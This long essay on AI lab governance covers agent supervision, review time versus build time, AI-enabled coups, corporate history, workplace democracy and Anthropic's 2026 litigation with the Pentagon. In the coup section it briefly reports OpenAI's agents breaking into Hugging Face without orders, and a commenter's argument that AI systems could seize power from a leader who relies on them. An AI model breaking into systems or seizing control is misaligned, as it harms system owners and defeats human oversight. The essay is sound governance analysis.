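To catch hidden errors, a supervisor has to check finished work. If each check takes a twentieth of a day and each repair takes half a day, she can check everything from only about 13 agents. If she checks one result in ten, she can oversee about 84 agents but will miss nine tenths of the hidden errors. A firm that looks only at how many questions agents ask gets this backwards, because an agent that never flags a problem appears to need no supervision.

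TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' work at OpenAI can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A second agent could do some of the checking, but Li and Hai found that AI models often make the same mistakes, which suggests it would miss many of the first agent's errors.

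### Who ends up supervising whom

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to Garicano's model to see how it would change people's jobs and pay. Ide and Talamàs call the people who help workers with exceptions "solvers". In the model, firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. Computing power is assumed to be plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource.

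Suppose an agent solves 80% of problems and passes the rest to a human solver. Each of these takes half a unit of her time, and she has one unit, so she can support ten agents. An agent working alone produces 0.8 units of output, which is also its rental price. Ten agents would produce 8 units alone and 9.5 with help from a solver who can handle 95% of problems, and she earns the difference of 1.5. A solver who could handle every problem would earn 2, a third more for being able to solve another 5% of problems.

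In the model, the most knowledgeable people therefore always gain. People who know exactly as much as the AI lose, because firms can rent the AI instead. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

People's roles also depend on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the workers did, the best of those workers become solvers. The top solvers switch to supervising AI, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people and become less productive. If the AI knows as much as the solvers did, it gives the help itself. The weakest solvers move down into routine work, and each remaining solver supervises more workers. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than with AI that can work alone.

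Something like the second case may already be happening at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but the people who ran the sessions probably learned what was going wrong across the company. If researchers take their problems to an agent instead, a manager may lose an informal source of warnings.

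The model leaves out hidden errors, since its workers always know when they need help. It also ranks everyone on a single scale, so a solver knows everything her workers know. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets a person and an AI each know things the other doesn't, so together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. This seems closer to how work in a lab is done, but it makes supervision harder, because an agent's mistake may lie in the part of the work the supervisor understands less well.

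### Time to build and time to check

Agents can also speed up building a model more than they speed up checking it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long each new generation of models took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to review it. The review's contents would be fixed in advance and would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They call the length of the review "time to check" rather than "time to understand" because people may never finish understanding a model.

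Suppose a lab finishes a new model every two months, but its only review team needs three months for each one. The team finishes reviewing the first model three months after it is ready, and the delay grows by a month with each new model. By the time the team finishes reviewing the fifth model, seven months after it was ready, the lab has built three more.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison between review time and training time as a warning rather than a threshold. They see no reason in principle why a good review must take less time than training, or why people should lose control exactly when the two times are equal. The lab in the example could clear its backlog by hiring a second team, even though each review would still take longer than building a model. A review's length also doesn't determine its quality. They worry more about "review debt", which builds up when a lab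 trains or releases the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems with the last one. They want each lab to state in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step, so that this rule determines when it has to wait.

A company could make its figures look better by starting to time the building work late or by narrowing the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have an independent supervisor time both the building and the review. Until there is one, a lab would time them itself and publish its definitions. A lab could do this alone and without slowing down, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave binding consequences to a contract, so that the first lab to act does not fall behind.

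METR's outside review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and covered only how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. If the central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress during the review as it used to make in five months. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so others cannot easily check METR's findings.

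Restricting one model may not slow a lab much. In August, OpenAI limited work on its model Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### Would leaders still need their staff?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson also discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and they fail if enough soldiers, officials or engineers refuse. AI systems that could do the same work, and would obey, would remove that check. The paper is mainly about taking over a country, but a milder version of the argument applies to a chief executive who wants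 something the staff would refuse to build.

The argument assumes that staff refusal restrains leaders. Sometimes it does, as when Google's employees opposed the company's work on drone footage in 2018. But their 2026 campaign against military work failed, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to help reinstate a chief executive whom the board had fired. So staff refusal protects the public only when the staff happen to want what is good for the public.

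It also assumes that AI can replace the people who might refuse. In late 2026, AI mostly could not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found that AI research had not sped up significantly overall and that people were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. At OpenAI, the researchers who handle safety and the later stages of training credited people with every main idea behind two recent models, though some who work on the first stage had developed ideas together with an agent. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training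 on its own.

The current situation may not last long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. At a 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts expected fully automated research that people would find hard to control, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

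Staff lose leverage over a lab when agents can do the work of the people who leave. An assistant that only doubles everyone's output does not have this effect. If half of a lab's 1,000 researchers walk out, the lab still loses half its output, and rivals with the same tools pull ahead. There are some signs that agents are starting to replace colleagues' work. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what staff would really give up.

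The power to refuse could also shrink to a few people before it disappears. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI makes the top experts more valuable and replaces people who know only as much as it does. Suppose each person who learns of an illegal plan has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the plan needs 100 people, it stays secret about 13% of the time. If it needs five, it stays secret about 90% of the time. It is also much easier for a leader to find five loyal people than 100.

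One reply is that a company's leaders would still need the cooperation of people outside the lab. A company needs chip suppliers, customers and banks, and anyone who wants to take over a country has to deal with its army. This is a good reply to the fear of a coup in the near future, but a weaker one to the fear that a chief executive will release a risky model, because a release may need the cooperation of only a few people.

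Another option is to share access to the strongest systems among several people, so that no leader can use them alone or in secret. Directors and safety staff could also use the same systems to check what the leader was doing. But a rule that two people must approve each use achieves little if one of them can dismiss the other. Sharing access also conflicts with security, since a lab worried about theft or escape will want fewer people to have access, which leaves fewer people able to notice misuse.

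Developers could also design AI systems to refuse unlawful orders or report them. If this worked, every copy would refuse, and a leader could not get around it by finding a more willing employee. But anyone who controlled the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, so outsiders would have to test the version the company uses internally as well as the one it sells. Someone would also have to check the reports for false alarms. If agents did a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, there would be ten false alarms a day.

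Finally, a leader who replaced the staff with AI would depend on the AI instead. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for AI systems to seize power themselves, because the leader would have to trust the systems and could not easily use people to control them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without being ordered to, so a leader would be unwise to count on AI agents to obey.

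## Why are companies not governed like states, and should they be?

Neither an AI lab's staff nor the public elects the lab's leaders. People in a democracy would object to an unelected mayor, but most accept an unelected chief executive because a company is private and a city is not. That distinction is more recent than it seems. For centuries, owning land often meant governing the people on it, and some early trading companies ruled whole territories.

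### When owners were also rulers

*Property and Sovereignty* (Cohen, 1927) describes how closely owning land was tied to governing people under feudalism. A baron ran a court because he owned the land, and could decide whom his ward married. Even in the eighteenth century, the Prince of Hesse could sell his subjects to the king of England as soldiers.

The English crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. From 1765 the company collected taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 men. Stockholders in London elected its directors, and the people of Bengal had no vote. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858, after a large rebellion. The Massachusetts Bay Company became a government after its leaders took its charter with them to America. Its general meeting grew into the colony's legislature, which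 is still called the General Court.

Each of these companies needed its own charter, which rulers usually granted in return for something they wanted, such as a colony or a bridge. General incorporation laws ended this bargaining. From 1811, New York let manufacturers form companies by filing papers, at first with limits on their capital and lifespan, and Britain passed a broader law in 1844. By the end of the century, most founders could set up a company without showing that it served any public purpose. Pagano (2026), in *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism*, points out that modern business corporations have no built-in mission, unlike medieval ones, and that investors can freely buy, sell or dissolve them. Anthropic's trust and stated purpose are, in this respect, an attempt to return to the medieval kind of corporation.

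Pagano also compares today's companies that monopolise knowledge with the chartered companies, because both exercise political power and set the terms of the markets they trade in. The comparison has limits, since no AI company collects taxes from a territory, as some chartered companies did.

*The separation of the economic and the political in capitalism* (Wood, 1981) gives a Marxist account of how economic and political power separated. Peasants usually had land to work, so a feudal lord needed force or legal privilege to take part of what they produced. The lord owed military and legal services in return for his own land, and this made him a fragment of the state. Under capitalism, most workers have no land or machinery, so they have to work for someone who does. The employer needs no soldiers, because the state keeps a monopoly of force and uses it to protect property.

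On this account, owners gave up their courts and armies but gained much closer control over work, and they shed the public duties that had come with a lord's power. Wood therefore calls capitalism a "privatization" of political power, a description people usually apply to feudalism. Decisions about what a society produces and how people spend their working days moved out of politics, so the state could give everyone a vote without threatening owners' control of production. A dispute over wages looks like a private matter between a firm and its staff, whereas a medieval dispute over rent readily became a challenge to the lord's authority.

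This explanation fits a mill worker with no savings better than it fits an AI researcher who could afford to retire. But Wood also holds that competition compels owners to keep expanding. That fits the AI labs rather well, since their leaders have said that no lab can slow down alone.

### What owners can make other people do

Cohen rejected lawyers' traditional distinction between property, as rule over things, and sovereignty, as rule over people. A property right is a relation between the owner and other people, and the law mainly gives the owner the right to keep them out. If a farmer owns the only good field in the valley, the law stops his neighbours from using it without his consent, so if they need the field to eat, he can make them work for him. In Cohen's words, "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", where imperium is the Roman term for a ruler's power.

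Owners also have a power close to taxation. When a court decides that a gas company may earn 6% on its investment, it grants the company part of what other people will produce in future. Companies that standardise and advertise products also largely determine what everyone else can buy. By the same reasoning, an AI company has some power over a hospital that has built its records system around the company's model, because the company can change the price or withdraw the model. It has much less power over a hobbyist who could switch models in an afternoon.

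Cohen did not think this counted against private property as such, because civilised life may need some compulsion in the economy as well as in politics. He wanted people to judge property law as they would any form of government, and to decide case by case where private enterprise should be free. His immediate target was a Supreme Court decision against minimum wage laws. He thought the decision had handed part of the state's sovereignty to employers. The court reversed its position in 1937.

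In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, Merrill agrees that property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government, but denies that more of one always means less of the other, because an owner needs a good deal of help from the state to keep strangers out or sell to them. In *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, Ripstein objects more strongly, arguing that owners and rulers can both tell others what to do, but about different things. People who confuse the two may think of owners as stewards, or of a country as its ruler's estate, as the Prince of Hesse did.

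Ripstein's distinction gives owners a good reason to reject some demands for a public say. For example, a lab can decide who enters its offices without asking anyone. But owning the chips does not so clearly entitle the lab to risk the lives of people who have never dealt with it.

### The case for keeping economic and public authority apart

A person who dislikes a product or an employer can often choose another without persuading a majority. An election can leave 49% of voters living with a result they opposed, whereas some firm will probably serve a minority of 49% in a market, and perhaps even one of 2%.

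Owners also have a reason to decide carefully, because they lose money when they are wrong. If a whole country voted on which car a manufacturer should build next, hardly any voter would have reason to study the question. Managers also face pressure from markets. Customers may leave a badly run company within weeks, and takeovers add to the pressure, as the law professor Henry Manne explained in 1965. When a badly run company's share price falls, someone else can buy control cheaply and replace the managers. Cohen, who also criticized business, granted that farms and factories had generally produced more under private ownership.

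The economist Milton Friedman added a political argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). If the state runs the economy, its critics depend on it for their jobs, printing presses and meeting halls. When thousands of private owners control these things, a critic needs only one who is willing to help. Friedman's examples included Hollywood screenwriters blacklisted as suspected communists. Some kept selling scripts under false names, because producers wanted good scripts, and one won an Oscar. Under a single government studio they would have had no other buyer, although private studios had enforced the blacklist themselves.

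Friedman's argument is a serious objection to putting the AI labs under direct government control. A government that commanded the strongest models could use them against its opponents, with no independent company able to refuse. Anthropic refused in this way when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, though it lost business with the Pentagon's contractors as a result. But the argument holds only if private power is dispersed. Each of the three or four leading labs has much more power over everyone else than one of a thousand printers did, and a government needs to win over only a few chief executives.

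The argument from losses also weakens when a company can do more damage than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can gain $2 billion from releasing a product, but there is a 5% chance that the product will instead cause $100 billion in harm and bankrupt the company. Shareholders can normally lose no more than their shares, so the owners gain on average:

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = $1.4 billion.

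Counting everyone's losses, the average result is a loss:

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −$3.1 billion.

A well-informed owner who cared only about money would go ahead, and the people who bear the rest of the harm cannot protect themselves by switching to a competitor.

Markets also don't always punish short-sighted decisions in time. Cohen believed that the leading American brewers had seen Prohibition coming and could have saved millions by cutting their ties with the saloons, but that their stockholders would never have accepted the large temporary loss.

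### Dahl's argument for democracy in the firm

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that people who believe in democratic government should also believe in democratic firms. The main steps are these:

1. A firm makes decisions that bind its members. Managers set hours, assign tasks and close plants, and can punish people who disobey.
2. The people subject to binding decisions should have the final say over them, because their interests count equally and nobody subject to the rules should have to leave them to outsiders.
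3. The members are competent to take part. Adults are normally the best judges of their own interests, and no small group is so much wiser that it should rule the rest.
4. These are the reasons for democracy in a state. If they are good reasons there, they are good reasons in a firm.

Dahl used "members" to mean the people who work in the firm. He favoured firms that their workers own together and govern with one vote each. Workers could elect a board that hired managers, much as shareholders do now, so they would not have to vote on every decision.

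The argument only has force for people who accept democracy in the state. To reject it, they have to show that firms and states differ in a way that matters to why democracy is justified. It is not enough that companies sell things and governments pass laws. *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) considers six objections to the comparison, including those based on consent, exit, ownership and expertise, and rejects them all.

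**Consent and exit.** One argument for governing companies differently from states is that employees sign a contract and can resign, whereas most citizens are born under their government. One reply is that agreeing to join something does not settle how it should be governed. People who choose to move to a new country and become citizens still get a vote. Dahl compared firms with towns, which residents can often leave more easily than workers can leave a job. Few people think this entitles a town to do without elections.

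In the 1880s, George Pullman built a town near Chicago for workers at his railway car company. The company owned the houses, shops and church, though nobody had to live there. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. The philosopher Michael Walzer asked in 1983 why people who reject Pullman's rule over the town should accept it in the factory. A defender of his authority in the factory can answer that the company ruled much more of its workers' lives when it was also their landlord.

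The objection that people can leave a company seems partly right. The easier it is to leave, the less a person needs a vote as protection. A famous researcher whom every lab would hire needs one much less than an engineer whose visa depends on her job. But being able to leave doesn't protect people outside the company who may suffer from what it makes.

Landemore and Ferreras dispute that owning a company's shares gives someone the right to govern people. The argument for shareholder control is that shareholders put up the money, so only they should decide how the company uses it. But buying every house in a village would entitle a landlord to the rent without making them mayor. States, too, once limited the vote to people with property. In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy uses the comparison with the state against the claim that only suppliers of capital should have a say,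 but defends the comparison only with qualifications.

A practical version of this objection is harder to answer. Investors might refuse to fund a company they could not control, and an AI lab needs enormous sums. The German evidence on giving employees a third of the board seats is reassuring, but it does not show that investors would be as willing to fund a lab whose staff held every seat.

**Expertise.** Voters who have never run a central bank elect people who appoint someone competent to run it, and employees who have never run a company could choose its leaders in the same way. Dahl thought workers should be compared with shareholders, because neither group manages the firm directly. Workers usually know more about the firm than shareholders do. This argument is especially strong at an AI lab, where an engineer is likely to understand a model's risks better than someone who owns shares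 through a pension fund.

Isabelle Ferreras proposed a compromise in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), in which a company would have one chamber for investors and another for workers, like the two houses of a parliament. Major decisions would need a majority in both, so the chambers would be in series, in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. Fleurbaey, in *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, sees a risk of gridlock. Another problem is that if managers no longer work mainly for shareholders, it is unclear what counts as managing well. A chief executive could excuse losses by saying she had served the staff, or excuse treating the staff badly by pointing to the profits. Fleurbaey thinks a theory of what a company owes to everyone with a stake in it might help with both problems.

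### Are employers private governments?

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson counts an arrangement as government wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. A government is private if those in charge can treat their decisions as none of the business of the people they govern. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments. Her examples include Apple searching its shop workers' bags, which took up to half an hour of their unpaid time a day, and employers firing workers for what they said or did outside work.

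Anderson thinks the early supporters of free markets would have been surprised by how few workers ended up self-employed. Adam Smith wrote before large factories were common, and hoped freer markets would let many more people work for themselves. Later writers kept using the same language of freedom after the Industrial Revolution had put most workers under a boss. Anderson wants workers to have firmer legal rights, some say in how their workplaces are run, and an easier time leaving. She takes German codetermination as one promising model, but does not insist on full workplace democracy.

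The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that Anderson exaggerates. Employers compete for workers, so those who treat people badly have to pay more or lose them, and many offer more comfort and freedom than the law requires. Workers also benefit when a firm can dismiss a colleague who harasses them. Cowen's reply is strongest where workers are scarce, as they are for now at the top of the AI industry. Even there, OpenAI's security staff asked to search researchers' personal phones, and until 2024 the company threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it. The exit terms fit Anderson's account particularly well because they gave the company power over what people said after they left.

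Her argument concerns the people who take orders, though. A lab could give its staff every right she asks for and still release a product that harms millions of other people.

### Are companies really private?

*Beyond Public and Private* (Ciepley, 2013) argues more broadly that contracts alone could not produce a corporation, because the state grants both its legal personhood and its managers' authority. This challenges the usual view of a company as a web of contracts between investors, managers and staff.

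If a shareholder in an AI lab goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the lab's chips. The law imposes this limit on the creditors without their agreement, so corporations are not simply private. They are not simply public either, because private people organise and finance them. Ciepley calls them "franchise governments" because the state lets private people exercise powers that come from government, roughly as a restaurant chain lets a local owner trade under its name on certain terms.

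If this is right, a government can change the terms of incorporation without intruding on something that existed before government. It could attach duties to the privilege of incorporation, as rulers did when they granted charters one at a time.

Singer (2018), in *The Corporation's Governmental Provenance and Its Significance*, accepts that corporations cannot exist without government but denies that this makes them morally special, because markets and contracts also need government. A democratic state may rearrange corporate or market activity for the sake of social and political values, so it does not need a special theory of corporations to justify regulating them. On Singer's view, if five partners without a corporate charter built a dangerous AI model in a warehouse, the state would have as good a reason to stop them as to stop Google. Claassen responds to this objection by keeping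 the idea that the state grants corporate power but broadening its scope.

Singer's point seems more useful for AI. A rule about dangerous models should apply to whoever can build them, because one that applied only to corporations would encourage people to use another legal form. Ciepley's argument is still a good reply to a company that claims a natural right to be left alone.

### Why governments defer to business

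The state has great legal power over companies, but officials may hesitate to use it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, business leaders decide where to invest, what to build and whom to employ. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but the government cannot order private companies to invest. It has to make investing attractive, so officials listen to business leaders more than to other groups. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business.

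A company can influence a minister without bribery or even lobbying. Suppose a minister is considering a safety rule that would cost an AI company $2 billion a year, and the company is about to choose a site for a $50 billion data centre. The minister can see the risk to local jobs without being told. Lost jobs would be in the news before the next election, while nobody would notice an accident that the rule had prevented. The minister may therefore soften the rule, and the public record would show no pressure from the company.

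Lindblom's argument suggests that private owners strong enough to check the state, as Friedman wanted, may also be strong enough to stop it doing what most voters want. Lindblom concluded that the large private corporation does not fit into democratic theory.

Lindblom's critics replied that business often loses. The political scientist David Vogel pointed out that American companies had failed to stop a long series of laws on pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Vogel argued that business has less influence when the economy is doing well, because voters worry less about jobs. Companies also disagree with each other, and an AI lab may support a rule partly because complying would cost a rival more. Lindblom's claim therefore holds better as a tendency than as a universal rule. It is probably stronger when a government believes that a few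 companies will decide both its economic growth and its military position, because the government then fears losing to other countries as well as losing jobs.

### Who should count as a member?

Dahl's conclusion depends on who belongs to the firm, which is hard to decide even in ordinary cooperatives. *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (Cockburn and Preminger, 2023) uses the case of a worker-owned firm to argue that workplace democracy raises new political questions about who can vote and how workers move across the firm's boundaries. Mondragon, a large Spanish federation of worker cooperatives, employs thousands of people at plants abroad, few of whom are members with a vote. A democratic AI lab would have to decide whether the contractors who label its data and the cleaners sent by an agency should have a vote. Members also have a reason to keep the group small, because each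 new member dilutes their votes and their share of the profits.

Wherever a lab draws that line, far more people will be outside it than inside. If a lab has 5,000 employees and its models affect a billion people, there are 200,000 outsiders for every employee. If AI agents then let the lab cut its staff to 500, employee democracy would mean rule by an even smaller group of well-paid specialists.

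Two principles differ on who should have a say. The membership principle, which Dahl's argument relies on, gives a vote to the people who have to obey a body's decisions. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. An AI lab's employees would get a vote under the membership principle because they have to obey its managers. If a criminal uses the lab's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim would have a say only under the all-affected principle, because they are affected but don't have to obey the company.

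Being affected by a decision cannot be enough to give someone a vote on it, so the all-affected principle fails in ordinary life. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband may affect all of them deeply, but they do not get to vote on it. Similarly, a café owner has no right to vote on whether another café opens next door, even though the new café may ruin the owner's business.

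A better version would give people a say only when a decision threatens something they have a claim to. The suitors have no claim to the marriage, whereas people do have a claim not to be killed in someone else's experiment. A lab could change its chatbot's tone without anyone's permission, but it would owe outsiders some kind of say before training a model that might help a terrorist start a pandemic.

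Even so, it is hard to work out who is affected. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this depends partly on what the voters decide, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. If a lab might release a model or shelve it, the people a release would harm are affected by the choice even if the lab shelves it. The vote would therefore have to include everyone any option might affect. Goodin concluded that in principle this could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

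Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about the stakes. Suppose each of a lab's 5,000 employees would gain $100,000 from a release, or $500 million in total, and the release would give each of a billion outsiders a one-in-a-million chance of dying. At $10 million per life, which is near the figure American regulators use, that risk is valued at $10 a person, or $10 billion in total. The outsiders should then have about 95% of the power. If the risk is a hundredth as large, their stake falls to $100 million and their share to about 17%. People would have to agree on how dangerous the model was before they could allocate votes on whether it was safe to release.

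A worldwide vote would also be very hard to run. No organization has a register of the world's adults, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely. Children and people not yet born could not vote, although they may have the most at stake. One vote per country would give Tuvalu as much power as India, while one vote per person would give India and China together more than a third of the votes. Voters would need information about the model that the lab has good reasons to keep from criminals. They would also disagree about what was in their interest. A patient with an incurable disease, who is affected as much as anyone, might lose her only chance of treatment if a vote delayed the model by two years.

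These problems are stronger objections to a single global ballot than to other ways of giving people a say. People can have a right to information, a right to object before a decision, or a claim to compensation afterwards, and none of these requires a complete list of voters. In practice, most people have to rely on a government to act for them, which works best for citizens of the country where the lab is based. Someone in Nairobi whose job or safety depends on a model from San Francisco has no vote in the company or in Californian or US federal elections.

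## What can governments make an AI company do?

A government can order an AI company to do something only if a law gives it that power. It can also ask, bargain or threaten, and a company that needs contracts and licences may then do things that no law requires. American officials used both legal orders and informal pressure on the leading labs in 2026, and it was often hard to tell which they were using.

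### Buying, and refusing to buy

A government buying software can ask for any terms, and the seller can refuse them. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a person making the decision. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

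The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Alternatively, he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

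Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's main argument was about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, rather than "unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government also had a practical worry, that a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's permission. Emil Michael,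 who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic sells. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made much more surveillance possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

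Both arguments can be right as long as the government has another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. If Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work, its refusal would have nearly amounted to a veto over defence policy, and the case for compelling it would have been much stronger. The government's argument is also weaker for surveillance at home than for decisions on a battlefield, because the people under surveillance are the voters, and "lawful" may in practice mean whatever the department's own lawyers conclude, sometimes in secret.

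### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first.

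Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, so he probably did not think Anthropic was a saboteur.

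She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything. In her view, a government acts as a customer when it ends a contract, but it uses "sovereign power, not contractual power" when it bans a company from all federal work and tells other firms to shun it. Lawfare, a legal publication, had similarly argued before the ruling that the government needed no extraordinary powers to end its contracts, decline to renew them or tell a contractor not to use Claude on a particular job.

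The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, in a two-to-one decision under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude not to do certain things counts as manipulation, even if the motive is good. Anthropic's inability to change old versions of Claude offered little reassurance, because the Pentagon would also need new ones.

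Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). She thought the law was aimed at deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggested it had other threats in mind.

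The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, so the rulings are compatible on that point. But they conflict about why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason, while the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin's explanation seems better for the government-wide ban, which also covered agencies with no weapons that Claude could disable, such as those that run housing programmes. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the Pentagon's own systems, which were all the majority had to consider.

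For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither case is necessarily over. The government appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit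 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic was therefore able to refuse, and it kept both limits. But it estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, whereas an ordinary customer cancelling the contract would have cost it at most $200 million over two years.

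Some of that threat came from Hegseth's written announcement that military contractors could not do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. But the Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed.

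### Export controls and early access

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive American technology goes to foreigners, including foreign citizens inside the United States. The department has mostly used them for goods such as advanced chips and machine parts with military uses. On June 12, 2026, it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. A company that ignores an export restriction risks heavy fines and criminal charges, so Anthropic had much less room to refuse than it had with the Pentagon's contract.

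In the same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. An executive order instructs officials, and it cannot require a private company to hand over a model unless a statute supports it. OpenAI nevertheless limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model when the government asked it to.

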